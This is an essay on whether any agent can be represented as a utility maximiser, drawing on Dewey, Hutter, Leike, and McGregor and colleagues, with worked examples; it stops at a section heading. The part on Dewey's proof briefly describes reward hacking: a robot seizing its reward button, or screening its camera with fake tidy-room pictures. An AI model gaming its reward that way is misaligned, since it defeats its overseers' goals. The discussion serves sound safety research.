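# Can any agent be represented as a utility maximiser?

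## Agents, histories and utility functions

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. For each option, an expected utility maximiser multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the option with the largest total. Economists use the theory to model consumers and investors, many philosophers treat it as a standard of rational choice, and artificial intelligence researchers base much of their theory of ideal agents on it.

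Without further restrictions, the label "utility maximiser" excludes very little behaviour. Any deterministic agent maximises some utility function, for instance the *indicator utility*, which equals 1 if every recorded action matches what that agent would do and 0 otherwise. Whether the label is still informative depends on what counts as an outcome and how much freedom one has in choosing the function.

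### Actions, observations and histories

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent acts and the environment responds with some input. Both a thermostat and a person fit this description.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a convenient finite model of an agent interacting with its environment. In each round the agent picks an action $a$ from a finite set and then receives an observation $o$ from another finite set. The record of the first $m$ rounds is a *history*, $h_m = a_1o_1a_2o_2\dots a_mo_m$. The interaction stops after $n$ rounds, and a history of all $n$ rounds is *complete*.

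A *policy* $\pi$ gives, for every history, the probabilities of the agent's next actions. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. An *environment* $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the next observation, given the history and the latest action. Write $\pi(a\mid h)$ for the first kind of probability and $\mu(o\mid ha)$ for the second. Multiplying them round by round gives the probability of a whole history:

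$$P(h_m\mid\pi,\mu)=\pi(a_1)\,\mu(o_1\mid a_1)\times\pi(a_2\mid h_1)\,\mu(o_2\mid h_1a_2)\times\dots\times\pi(a_m\mid h_{m-1})\,\mu(o_m\mid h_{m-1}a_m).$$

The agent may not know which environment it is in. Its *prior* $\xi$ assigns a probability to each candidate environment before the first observation, and Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards the environments that made the actual observations likely. Averaging the formula above over the prior gives $P(h\mid\pi,\xi)$, the probability the agent assigns to history $h$ under $\pi$.

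All that remains is a utility function $U$, which assigns a real number to every complete history. (Armstrong and colleagues call it a reward function.) The agent's policy is then one that solves

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{h\in\mathcal H_n}P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\,U(h),$$

where $\mathcal H_n$ is the set of complete histories. The AI researcher Daniel Dewey's term for such an agent is an *observation-utility maximiser*. Despite the name, $U$ may depend on the actions as well as the observations, and on their order. It may depend on nothing except whether the third action was the same as the first.

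Many authors use a narrower class of utility functions. In AIXI, Hutter's ideal (and uncomputable) agent for an unknown environment, each input includes a numerical reward, and utility is the sum of the rewards. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead lets utility be any assignment of numbers between 0 and 1 to histories. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to continuous utility functions on histories, but some of the agent's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. If we interpret this as a chance that the agent dies, we must also assign utilities to truncated histories. This problem does not arise with a fixed number of rounds and ordinary probabilities.

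### A three-step agent

As a small example, suppose an agent has two actions, L and R, and two observations, 0 and 1. It interacts for three rounds, acting first in each. Each round can go four ways, so there are $4^3=64$ complete histories.

The agent chooses its first action before seeing any observation, its second after one of two possible observations, and its third after one of four possible pairs of observations. That makes $1+2+4=7$ decision points with two options at each, so there are $2^7=128$ deterministic policies. The last observation comes too late to affect any action, although $U$ can still depend on it.

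This count ignores the agent's own past actions, which are part of the history. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) represents the seven decision points as the nodes of a tree, with a branch for each observation. Counting by full histories instead gives $1+4+16=21$ decision points and $2^{21}=2{,}097{,}152$ policies. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, explain why the larger number is misleading. A deterministic agent can work out what it did from what it has seen, so under any one policy most of the 21 histories never occur, and policies that differ only at those histories behave identically. Each of the 128 behaviours therefore appears $2^{14}$ times in the longer list. Past actions can't always be left out when policies are random. If the agent tosses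 a coin to choose its first action, its observations need not reveal which action it took, and the policy may need the full history.

Suppose this agent's utility $U$ is the number of 1s it observes, and its prior is split evenly between two environments. In one, L always produces a 1 and R always produces a 0. In the other, it is the reverse. The best plan is to try either action, then repeat it for both remaining rounds if it produces a 1 and switch to the other action for both if it doesn't. This plan has an expected utility of 2.5, with 0.5 from the first round and 1 from each of the other two. Choosing L every time has an expected utility of only 1.5.

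Eight of the 128 policies achieve 2.5, and the other 120 all do worse. The first action can be either L or R. An agent following the plan gives probability zero to seeing 0 then 0, or 1 then 0, so the actions the policy lists for those two decision points make no difference. These three binary choices give $2\times2\times2=8$ policies.

### Ties

A utility function, with beliefs where needed, is a *representation* of a policy if the policy is optimal under it. This requirement is weak because several policies can be optimal under the same utility function. If $U$ is a constant $c$, every policy has expected utility $c$, because the probabilities of the complete histories add up to 1. All 128 policies are then optimal, along with every random policy, so a constant utility function is a representation of any policy.

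A representation is *strict* if the policy it represents is the only optimal one. With the prior above, eight policies are optimal for the utility function that counts 1s, so it strictly represents none of them. This is partly due to the agent's beliefs. If the agent is certain that it will never reach some decision point, its action there cannot affect its expected utility, whatever $U$ is. A representation that is strict across all seven decision points therefore requires a prior under which the policy has some chance of reaching each of them, such as one where a fair coin toss determines each observation.

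In a footnote, Hutter breaks ties by choosing the first optimal policy in lexicographic order. This produces a definite agent, but the tie-breaking rule then determines some of the agent's behaviour, and all of it when the utility function is constant.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known argument for utility functions starts from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in the 1940s. Take a finite set of outcomes, and call any probability distribution over them a *lottery*. Write $p\succeq q$ if the agent finds lottery $p$ at least as good as $q$, and $p\succ q$ if it finds $p$ strictly better. The theorem has four axioms:

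- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $p\succeq q$ or $q\succeq p$.
- Transitivity: if $p\succeq q$ and $q\succeq r$, then $p\succeq r$. (Circular preferences violate this one.)
- Continuity: if $p\succ q\succ r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is better than $q$, and some other mixture of them is worse than $q$.
- Independence: mixing $p$ and $q$ with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

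If the agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that

$$p\succeq q\iff\sum_x p(x)u(x)\ \ge\ \sum_x q(x)u(x),$$

and $u$ is unique except that $au+b$, with $a>0$, serves equally well.

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, sets out the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome $x$ in between, the utility $u(x)$ is the probability $\alpha$ at which the agent is indifferent between having $x$ for certain and having the best outcome with probability $\alpha$ and the worst otherwise. Li's example is a traveller who ranks Paris above Rome and Rome above a remote village. If Rome is exactly as good as a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village, its utility is 0.7. Utilities of 5, 3.8 and 1 would express the same preferences as 1, 0.7 and 0. If the best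 and worst outcomes are equally good, every outcome gets 0. The theorem allows this constant utility because total indifference satisfies all the axioms.

(Li's printed continuity axiom has weak preferences, $p\succeq q\succeq r$ with $p\succ r$, where the usual version has strict ones. This is a slip with consequences. Put $q=p$, and the axiom demands a mixture of $p$ with something worse that beats $p$ itself, which independence forbids. Only a totally indifferent agent satisfies the axioms in that form. The strict version above avoids the problem.)

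The outcomes can be whole histories. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests trajectories, which are histories plus the hidden states of the world, as one possible set of outcomes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2023) also starts from preferences over histories. For the three-step agent, the outcomes would be the 64 complete histories, and each policy, combined with the prior, gives a lottery over them.

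But the theorem concerns a ranking of all lotteries, and an observer sees only the agent's choices. An observer who runs the agent often enough to see what it does at all seven decision points learns one policy out of 128. The observer still doesn't know how the agent would rank the other 127 among themselves, or whether it strictly preferred its own policy or merely broke a tie. The observer also learns nothing about lotteries that no policy can produce, such as the certainty of one particular history when the first observation is a coin toss. The proof needs comparisons involving such lotteries, because it sets the utility of each outcome by finding a lottery that the agent considers exactly as good as that outcome.

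The seriousness of the gap depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just choices or dispositions to choose, completeness is guaranteed, because the agent has to choose something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* contrasts this reading, popular among economists, with one on which preferences are judgments about what is better, where completeness is open to real doubt. Experimenters can close some of the gap by offering people many different menus, which can expose inconsistencies that observing a single policy never could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, much of the empirical work on expected utility tests the axioms of Leonard Savage's related theorem, which derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from preferences over acts.

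### Existence, uniqueness and prediction

"Can this agent be represented as a utility maximiser?" runs together three questions that have different answers.

The three-step agent can always be represented as a utility maximiser. If ties are allowed, a constant utility function is enough. If they are not, the indicator utility works, provided the policy is deterministic and the prior leaves every decision point reachable.

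Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem determines the utility function up to a choice of zero and unit, but it starts from a complete ranking of lotteries. Behaviour alone narrows the function down much less. There are $2^{64}$ utility functions that take only the values 0 and 1 on the 64 histories, but only 128 deterministic policies. If the agent's beliefs are also unknown, Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world-model with a goal. Levine imagines a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map wrongly marks a highway as the destination. A drone with an accurate map and the goal of delivering pizza to the highway would do the same.

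The hypothesis that an agent maximises some utility function over histories does not, by itself, predict the agent's unobserved actions. Suppose the observer has seen the agent act at three of its seven decision points. Sixteen policies fit these observations, and each maximises some utility function over histories, so this hypothesis eliminates none of them. A more specific hypothesis of utility maximisation, that the agent wants as many 1s as possible and starts with the even prior described earlier, rules out 120 of the 128 policies before the agent has done anything. It has predictive content because it specifies a particular $U$ and a particular prior in advance.

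When several utility functions fit an agent's past choices, prediction suffers only if they imply different future choices. The traveller's two sets of numbers for Paris, Rome and the village lead to the same choices everywhere, so they give the same predictions.

### Computed inside the agent or attributed from outside

Two machines could follow the same one of the eight best policies but work differently inside. One stores the prior and the utility function, calculates the expected utility of all 128 policies, and carries out one with the highest value. The other stores a table with seven entries. Nobody could tell them apart from outside in three rounds of interaction, and any utility function that represents one also represents the other. But only the first machine computes a utility function, while an observer supplies the one that represents the table.

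Philosophers and economists disagree about how much this matters. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) describe behaviourists as taking preferences and beliefs to be constructs that redescribe what people do. They defend mentalism, which takes preferences and beliefs to be real phenomena, like the electrons of physics. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg argue against the related idea that theorems like Savage's show what degrees of belief and utilities are. An agent could satisfy the axioms while having beliefs and desires quite different from those the theorem yields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants this possibility, but holds that inference to the best explanation still seems to favour treating the derived functions as descriptions of the agent's actual beliefs and desires.

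That inference looks reasonable when a simple utility function accounts for a great many choices, but seven table entries are very little evidence for it. The distinction should also matter to a behaviourist, because it affects what can be predicted if a fourth round is added. The first machine can recalculate and keep collecting 1s. The table has no entry for a fourth action, and the utility function that an observer attributed to the machine using it doesn't help predict what that machine will do.

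## An observation-utility maximiser that copies any agent

One early proof that every deterministic agent maximises some utility function over histories was a by-product of work on safe machine design. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argues against building highly intelligent agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to collect as much numerical reward as it can. It proposes observation-utility maximisers instead, and the proof shows that calling an agent an observation-utility maximiser tells us little about how it behaves.

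### From rewards to histories

In reinforcement learning, rewards reach the agent as part of its observations. Suppose a person presses a button to send a cleaning robot a reward of 1 whenever it tidies a room. The robot maximises its total reward $r_1+r_2+\dots+r_n$, and tidying rooms raises that total only because it gets the person to press the button. The robot's total would be higher if it could take the button and press it all day. Dewey concludes that such agents will often pursue goals that conflict with people's goals.

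Dewey therefore replaced the total with a utility function $U$ applied to the whole history. Suppose $U$ counts the tidy rooms in the robot's camera images, and the robot could rewrite $U$ so that every history gets the top score. It would evaluate that plan with its current $U$, which gives a low score to futures where it stops tidying, so it would leave $U$ alone. But it could still get a high score without tidying, for example by putting a screen that shows pictures of tidy rooms in front of its camera.

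Maximising summed reward is a special case, since $U$ can add up the rewards recorded in the history. Bill Hibbard objected that a utility maximiser can also be written as a reward maximiser, by setting every reward to zero except the last, which equals the expected utility. Dewey replied that rewards in this framework come from the environment, so nobody can turn an agent into a reward maximiser by redefining its rewards.

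### The proof

Dewey argued that very intelligent reward maximisers all behave badly in a characteristic way, and wanted a similar result about observation-utility maximisers. But observation-utility maximisers have no characteristic behaviour, because every agent is one. The proof is in an early draft of the paper, which Tyler (2011) shared with an online discussion group that April.

Let $A$ be a deterministic agent, and write $A(h)$ for the action it takes after history $h$. Define

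$$U_A(h_n)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_k=A(h_{k-1})\text{ for every } k=1,\dots,n,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that always acts as $A$ would produces only histories of the first kind, whatever it observes, so its expected utility is 1. Since $U_A$ never exceeds 1, no policy can do better, and $A$ is optimal.

The proof works whatever beliefs an observer attributes to $A$, however absurd. A policy's expected utility under $U_A$ is the probability that it matches $A$ in all $n$ rounds. For other policies this probability depends on the prior, but for $A$ itself it is 1 under every prior.

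Dewey's revised paper leaves the proof out. Dewey had four pages to cut before publication, so the omission is no sign of a mistake.

The three-step agent can also follow a policy that is very bad at collecting 1s. The policy starts with L, switches actions after seeing a 1, and repeats the last action after seeing a 0. With the even prior over the two environments described earlier, its expected number of 1s is 0.5, compared with 2.5 for the best policies. Its indicator utility assigns 1 to eight of the 64 complete histories, one for each possible sequence of three observations, and 0 to the other 56. Under that utility function, this policy is optimal and the policies that collect the most 1s are not.

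The same recipe gives each of the 128 policies its own utility function, so "This agent maximises some utility function over histories" is true of all 128. We choose all of $U$ after looking at the policy.

Once an observer has chosen a particular $U_A$, some policies are no longer optimal. If a fair coin toss determines each observation, every other policy has a lower expected utility than $A$. The next-best policies differ from $A$ only in the third action after one of the four possible pairs of observations. That pair occurs a quarter of the time, so these policies have an expected utility of 3/4. Under the two-environment prior, each policy ties with three others, because two of its seven decision points can't be reached.

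### After a slip, and when an episode ends early

$U_A$ does not determine what the agent does after an action that $A$ would not have chosen. Suppose $A$ always chooses L, but a faulty motor presses R in the first round. The history can no longer match $A$, so its utility will be 0 whatever the agent does next, and all the remaining actions tie. The three-step agent has 21 decision points, one for each full history, and 14 of them come after such a departure. All actions tie at those 14 points, even if $A$ has a definite rule for them, such as going back to L.

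This makes no difference to the behaviour of an agent that never deviates from its policy. But people usually want a description of an agent to cover what it would do if something made it deviate.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, uses the construction to argue that coherence alone doesn't make an AI system dangerous. His version scores each step separately, giving the agent 1 whenever it takes the action $A$ would take given the history so far, and 0 otherwise. Over $n$ rounds $A$ gets a total of $n$, and a policy that departs from $A$ gets less. After a slip, the agent can still gain utility in the remaining rounds by going back to following $A$, so following $A$ is the best course at all 21 decision points.

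This construction works as long as the number of rounds is fixed. Suppose instead that an episode can last up to ten rounds but ends early if the agent presses a "stop" button. $A$ presses "stop" in the first round, but would press L in every later round if it reached one. $A$ earns 1, because it matches itself once before the episode ends. Another agent presses something other than "stop" in the first round, which earns nothing, and then presses L for the remaining nine, which earns 9. So $A$ does not maximise the utility function that was supposed to represent it.

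David Krueger spotted this fault. He had co-authored an earlier version of the construction, which had a different purpose. That version appears in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), where Leike, Krueger and colleagues propose training AI systems on a reward function learned from people's feedback. To justify this, they first try to show that a suitable reward function exists. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. Suppose the agent gets a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far is in $H$. Then, they argue, every optimal policy will stay in $H$ with probability 1.

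Leike and colleagues require only that $H$ is not empty, which isn't quite enough. If $H$ contained only histories whose first observation is a 1, and a coin toss determined that observation, every policy would end up outside $H$ half the time. The argument needs a policy that can stay in $H$ whatever it observes. In Dewey's proof, $A$ is such a policy by definition.

Leike and colleagues point out that the existence of a reward function doesn't mean that anyone can find it. The learned model might be too small to represent it, might need an unreasonable amount of data, or might generalise wrongly to new situations. The trained agent might also fail to maximise the reward it gets. Their $H$ would normally contain many ways of behaving well, so the reward function, unlike $U_A$, wouldn't single out one policy.

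Krueger pointed out that this version makes utility depend on the entire history, so an agent that departs from the intended behaviour gets none from then on. Shah's version makes it depend only on the latest action, so an agent can give up utility at one step to keep the episode going and gain more at later steps. Shah agreed and explained that his simpler version assumed an endless interaction. But adding up utility over such an interaction gives an infinite total both for $A$ and for an agent that departs from $A$ once and then matches it for ever, so some further rule is needed to rank them.

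A small change deals with both problems: pay $3^{-t}$ for a match in round $t$. A match in round $t$ is then worth more than everything that could follow it, because

$$3^{-(t+1)}+3^{-(t+2)}+3^{-(t+3)}+\dots=\tfrac12\cdot 3^{-t}.$$

Departing from $A$ loses more utility than the agent could gain from any number of extra rounds. Pressing "stop" now earns 1/3, while departing once and then matching $A$ earns at most 1/6. Later matches still earn something after a departure, so the best policy returns to $A$. In the three-step case, following $A$ throughout earns $1/3+1/9+1/27=13/27$, and an agent that departs in the first round can still earn 4/27 by following $A$ in the other two.

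The rewards have to shrink this fast if the number of rounds is unlimited. With $2^{-t}$, pressing "stop" would earn the same 1/2 as departing once and then matching forever.

| Utility function | Press "stop" at once, as $A$ does | Depart once, then match nine times | Best action after a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the whole history matches | 1 | 0 | All actions tie |
| 1 for each match | 1 | 9 | Return to $A$, if the number of rounds is fixed |
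| 1 for each match before the first departure | 1 | 0 | All actions tie |
| $3^{-t}$ for a match in round $t$ | 1/3 | Just under 1/6 | Return to $A$ |

### Agents that toss coins

All these utility functions compare the agent's action with the action $A$ would take. If $A$ chooses at random, there may be no single action it would take.

One fix is to assign utility 1 to a history if $A$ had some chance of taking every action in it. This makes $A$ optimal, with an expected utility of 1, but the utility depends only on which actions $A$ might take, not on their probabilities. Suppose $A$ chooses L with probability 0.9 and R with probability 0.1 in the first round. An agent that chooses each with probability 0.5 also gets an expected utility of 1, as does one that always chooses R.

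No cleverer utility function over histories can recover them. Write $V_L$ for the expected utility of starting with L and then continuing as $A$ does, and $V_R$ for the same with R. An agent that starts with L with probability $p$ has an expected utility of

$$pV_L+(1-p)V_R.$$

The agent does best by always choosing L if $V_L$ is larger, and by always choosing R if $V_R$ is larger. If they are equal, every value of $p$ does equally well. So a $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 is never the only best choice, and a random policy can have a representation but never a strict one. The same reasoning applies to randomness in later rounds, because a random policy amounts to drawing one of the deterministic policies at random at the start. Its expected utility is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well.

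An observer can avoid this problem by changing what counts as an observation. If the history includes the agent's own coin toss, "L after heads, R after tails" is a deterministic policy, so it has a strict representation, as every deterministic policy does. Whether a random agent has a strict representation therefore depends partly on what the observer counts as part of the agent and what as part of its surroundings.

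McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, arrive at the same division between random and deterministic agents in a different setting. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. They model the system as a black box that takes in observations and puts out actions, possibly at random. To interpret it, an observer describes an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in, along with a "success" signal that the system can't see. The interpretation fits if the system's behaviour maximises the probability that success happens at least once.

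Every system has an interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is impossible in the supposed environment, all behaviour is equally good, as it is under a constant utility function. A system has a strict interpretation if and only if it is deterministic.

The proof, in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), by the same three authors, builds a "testing environment" for any given deterministic policy. As long as the system follows the policy, the environment sends a random observation in each round and produces a success with probability 3/4. After one wrong action, success is permanently impossible.

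A system that follows the policy eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other system might make a wrong move before its first success, and then it fails. Suppose there are two possible observations, and a system differs from the policy only in its third action, after one particular pair of observations. It fails if it has no success in the first three rounds (probability $(1/4)^3=1/64$) and also sees that pair (probability 1/4), so it fails with probability 1/256. This small difference is enough to make the policy the only optimal one.

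Like the coin-toss prior for the three-step agent, the random observations give the policy some chance of reaching every situation. Success also has to stay uncertain, because if it were guaranteed in the first round, the system could do anything afterwards and still maximise utility.

Requiring an interpretation to hold up over time, with the beliefs attributed to the system changing sensibly as it learns, excludes none of the trivial interpretations of systems with unlimited memory, although the updating can look odd. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at once. If it succeeds, it moves to a place where only action L would bring another success. If it fails, it moves to a place where only action R would bring a first success. It can't tell the two places apart. Its best action is R, even though it is probably in the place where L works, because there it has already succeeded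 and its next action doesn't matter. To maintain the interpretation, the observer has to update the system's supposed beliefs as if it had not yet succeeded. But McGregor and colleagues prove that the observer can always switch to an equivalent interpretation in which success happens at most once, and ordinary Bayesian updating then works.

Limits on memory change both results. McGregor and colleagues adapt a classic puzzle about an absent-minded driver. A motorway has endless identical exits, and the driver wants to take the second. The driver remembers nothing, not even whether any exits have gone by, and so must turn off with the same probability $p$ at every exit. The driver succeeds by passing the first exit and taking the second, which happens with probability $(1-p)p$. This probability reaches its maximum of 1/4 only at $p=1/2$. Always turning off and never turning off both fail for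 certain. Among drivers with no memory, the only optimal one therefore tosses a fair coin at each exit.

The averaging argument fails here because a driver with no memory can't draw a deterministic policy at the start and stick to it, which would require remembering the result of the draw. Sticking to one wouldn't help anyway, because neither of the two available deterministic policies ever succeeds. A driver who could remember passing an exit would drive past the first, take the second, and succeed every time.

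The demand for sensible updating also has some force here. Once the driver has passed the first exit, turning at the next one guarantees success. Given that update, a driver who turns nine times in ten would do better than one who tosses a fair coin. The interpretation that made the coin-tosser uniquely optimal at the start no longer fits after the driver passes the first exit.

### Utility functions with no optimal policy

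Every agent maximises some utility function, but some utility functions can't be maximised by any agent. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the agent chooses between 0 and 1 for ever. It is rewarded only the first time it chooses 1, and the reward is $1-1/t$ if that happens in round $t$. Choosing 1 in the second round earns 1/2, and in the hundredth it earns 0.99. The agent would always earn more by choosing 1 a round later, but it earns nothing if it waits for ever, so there is no best policy.

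This example doesn't refute Dewey's proof, because it starts from a utility function and looks for a policy, whereas the proof starts from a policy and constructs a utility function that makes it optimal. The agent that waits forever earns little reward in the example, but it is optimal under its own indicator utility, which assigns 1 to an unbroken run of 0s. With a fixed number of rounds the problem can't arise, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them must be at least as good as the rest.

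Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous to guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Roughly, histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Their example violates this because a history in which the agent waits a million rounds and then chooses 1 has a utility of almost 1, but the history in which it waits for ever has a utility of 0.

In an endless interaction, the indicator utility isn't continuous either. Two histories can agree with $A$ and each other for a million rounds, yet have utilities 0 and 1 because one later departs from $A$ and the other never does. So $U_A$ falls outside the class covered by Wyeth and Hutter's guarantee, but it still has an optimal policy because $A$ reaches the maximum of 1. The version with rewards of $3^{-t}$ is continuous, since the rewards after round $t$ add up to at most half of $3^{-t}$. Every deterministic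 agent therefore has a strict representation with a continuous utility, given a prior that makes each decision point reachable.

### Does the copy explain anything?

Tyler had argued for years that utility maximisation can describe any agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce, including people, and he welcomed Dewey's proof. An opponent compared the indicator utility to the Texas sharpshooter, who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole.

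The opponent objected that assigning utilities does nothing in the supposed maximiser. To find out which action has a utility of 1, the machine has to run a copy of $A$. It then labels the action that the copy chose with a 1 and performs it, so the choice is made before any utility is assigned. Tyler replied that a machine which assigns utilities to its actions and takes the one with the highest utility is a utility maximiser, whatever it contains. The labelling step therefore makes this machine a utility maximiser, and the construction was meant to show that such a machine exists for every computable agent.

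Tyler is right about what the proof establishes. The complaint about an idle step is also weaker than it looks, because a maximiser doesn't have to contain a working copy of $A$. For the three-step agent, a machine could store a list of the eight histories with utility 1, calculate the expected utility of all 128 policies, and carry out the best one. It would really do this calculation, and changing the list would change its behaviour.

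But whoever wrote that list had to know all seven of $A$'s actions already. The list is a policy in another form, so it can't help an observer who has seen only some of those actions predict the rest. The sharpshooter comparison is right about prediction, whether or not the machine contains a copy of $A$.

McGregor and colleagues similarly call their own result, in a sense, a "no-go theorem" for identifying agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal, since every deterministic system passes that test. They also doubt that it is often, if ever, useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does or fail. Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others, but the framework of McGregor and colleagues cannot yet express that difference. They suspect that accounting for the limits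 on what real agents can remember and compute would allow it to.

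## A reward maximiser whose beliefs are chosen to fit its behaviour

In Dewey's proof, the observer chooses the goal after seeing what the agent does. An observer can instead fix the goal in advance, as collecting as much reward as possible, and then choose beliefs that make the agent's behaviour the best way to pursue it. Such beliefs exist for any deterministic agent with a fixed lifetime, even if we require them to give some probability to every computable environment. This test seems stricter than Dewey's because the agent receives its rewards as numbers that anyone can record, so the observer can't invent a goal like the indicator utility.

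### AIXI and its prior

AIXI maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. In each round it receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and later rewards usually count for less. The *value* of a policy after some history is the expected weighted average of future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1.

The prior favours simple environments. To measure simplicity, we choose a universal machine, which is in effect a programming language that can express any program. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ of an environment $\nu$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, and AIXI gives $\nu$ a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight.

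Program lengths depend on the language, and a perverse language could have a very short command for a very strange environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, investigate how much harm this can do. They call a prior *universal* if it gives every computable environment a positive weight and the weights add up to at most 1. They count an environment as computable if a program can approximate its probabilities from below. Many different priors meet this definition. For example, we can halve all the weights in a universal prior and give the other half to one environment of our choice, and the result is still universal.

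### The dogmatic prior

Let $\pi$ be any computable deterministic policy, such as always pressing L. Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal prior $\xi$ and construct a new universal prior under which an agent that only wants reward will follow $\pi$.

The construction starts with a punishing environment $\nu$. As long as every action matches $\pi$, $\nu$ produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as $\xi$. After the first action that doesn't match, every reward is 0. A program can simulate $\nu$ because $\pi$ is computable.

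They then mix $\nu$ with the ordinary prior:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\nu$ gets a weight of 0.5 and $\xi$ gets 0.05. Only the ratio matters, so the agent is ten times as confident in $\nu$ as in $\xi$, with probabilities of $10/11$ and $1/11$. The new prior is universal because $\xi$ still contributes a positive weight for every computable environment.

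These probabilities never change while the agent follows $\pi$, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ then give every observation the same probability. The agent could get evidence against the threat only by deviating from $\pi$.

After any history in which the agent has obeyed, it assigns probability $10/11$ to getting no reward if it disobeys and $1/11$ to getting at most 1, so disobeying is worth at most $1/11\approx0.091$. If it goes on obeying, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same rewards, so obeying has the same value under $\nu$ as under $\xi$. If that value is more than 0.1, obeying is strictly better.

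In general, disobeying is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$, so $\pi$'s action is the only optimal one after every obedient history where $\xi$ gives $\pi$ a value above $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter call $\xi'$ the *dogmatic prior*, because fear of punishment makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right averages 1/3 per bit, while guessing at random would average 1/2. A dogmatic prior can still make AIXI follow the first policy.

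The construction also determines what the agent does after a slip. If a faulty motor makes the agent disobey once, its expected reward under $\nu$ is zero whatever it does next, so $\nu$ no longer affects its choices and it behaves as it would under the ordinary prior $\xi$. The indicator utility, by contrast, makes all actions tie after a slip. But the dogmatic prior may still describe the original agent wrongly, for example if that agent would have gone straight back to pressing L.

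### Lifetimes

The condition that $\pi$'s value stays above $\varepsilon$ is easy to meet if only a fixed number of rounds count. There are then finitely many histories, and $\xi$ gives $\pi$ a positive value after each of them because it always leaves some chance of high rewards. The observer can choose an $\varepsilon$ below the smallest of these values. $\pi$ also doesn't have to be computable, because a finite table can store all its relevant actions. So for each deterministic policy, there is a universal prior that makes it the only optimal behaviour for a reward maximiser with a finite lifetime. Random policies still have no strict representation, for the reason given earlier.

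If an agent's lifetime is unlimited, no universal prior makes it optimal to press L forever without ever receiving a reward. Every universal prior gives some positive weight $w$ to an environment where L brings no reward but pressing R once brings a reward of 1 in every round from then on. Zeros from L are no evidence against that environment, so the expected value of trying R is always at least $w$. Leike (2016) proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, which here is 0. Once the estimate falls below $w$, the agent should try R.

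But the observer can choose $w$ to be as small as they like, so the agent might press L a billion times first. For any number of rounds, some dogmatic prior makes the agent follow $\pi$ for at least that long, so no finite record of a deterministic agent's behaviour can refute the hypothesis.

Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior*, under which every policy is optimal for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ rounds. Assume there are two actions. The first $m$ bits of each program act as a scrambling key. If the $k$th bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's $k$th action for the other one before passing it to the simulated environment. All $2^m$ keys have equal weight. Whatever the agent does, the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward. For the three-step agent there are eight keys, and all 128 policies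 tie, just as they do under a constant utility function.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is *Pareto optimal* over a set of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. This criterion does not require a prior. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal over the computable environments, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is, so the criterion cannot distinguish between policies there.

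Suppose a rival $\sigma$ does at least as well as $\pi$ everywhere and better somewhere. Then the two must act differently after some history that both can reach. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is $\pi$'s and 0 forever if it isn't. $\pi$ does better than $\sigma$ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments". They are computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because the program only has to store one finite history and one action. Leike extends the proof to random policies, using a buddy environment that rewards an action $\pi$ is more likely to take than $\sigma$ is.

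### What admissibility excludes in statistics

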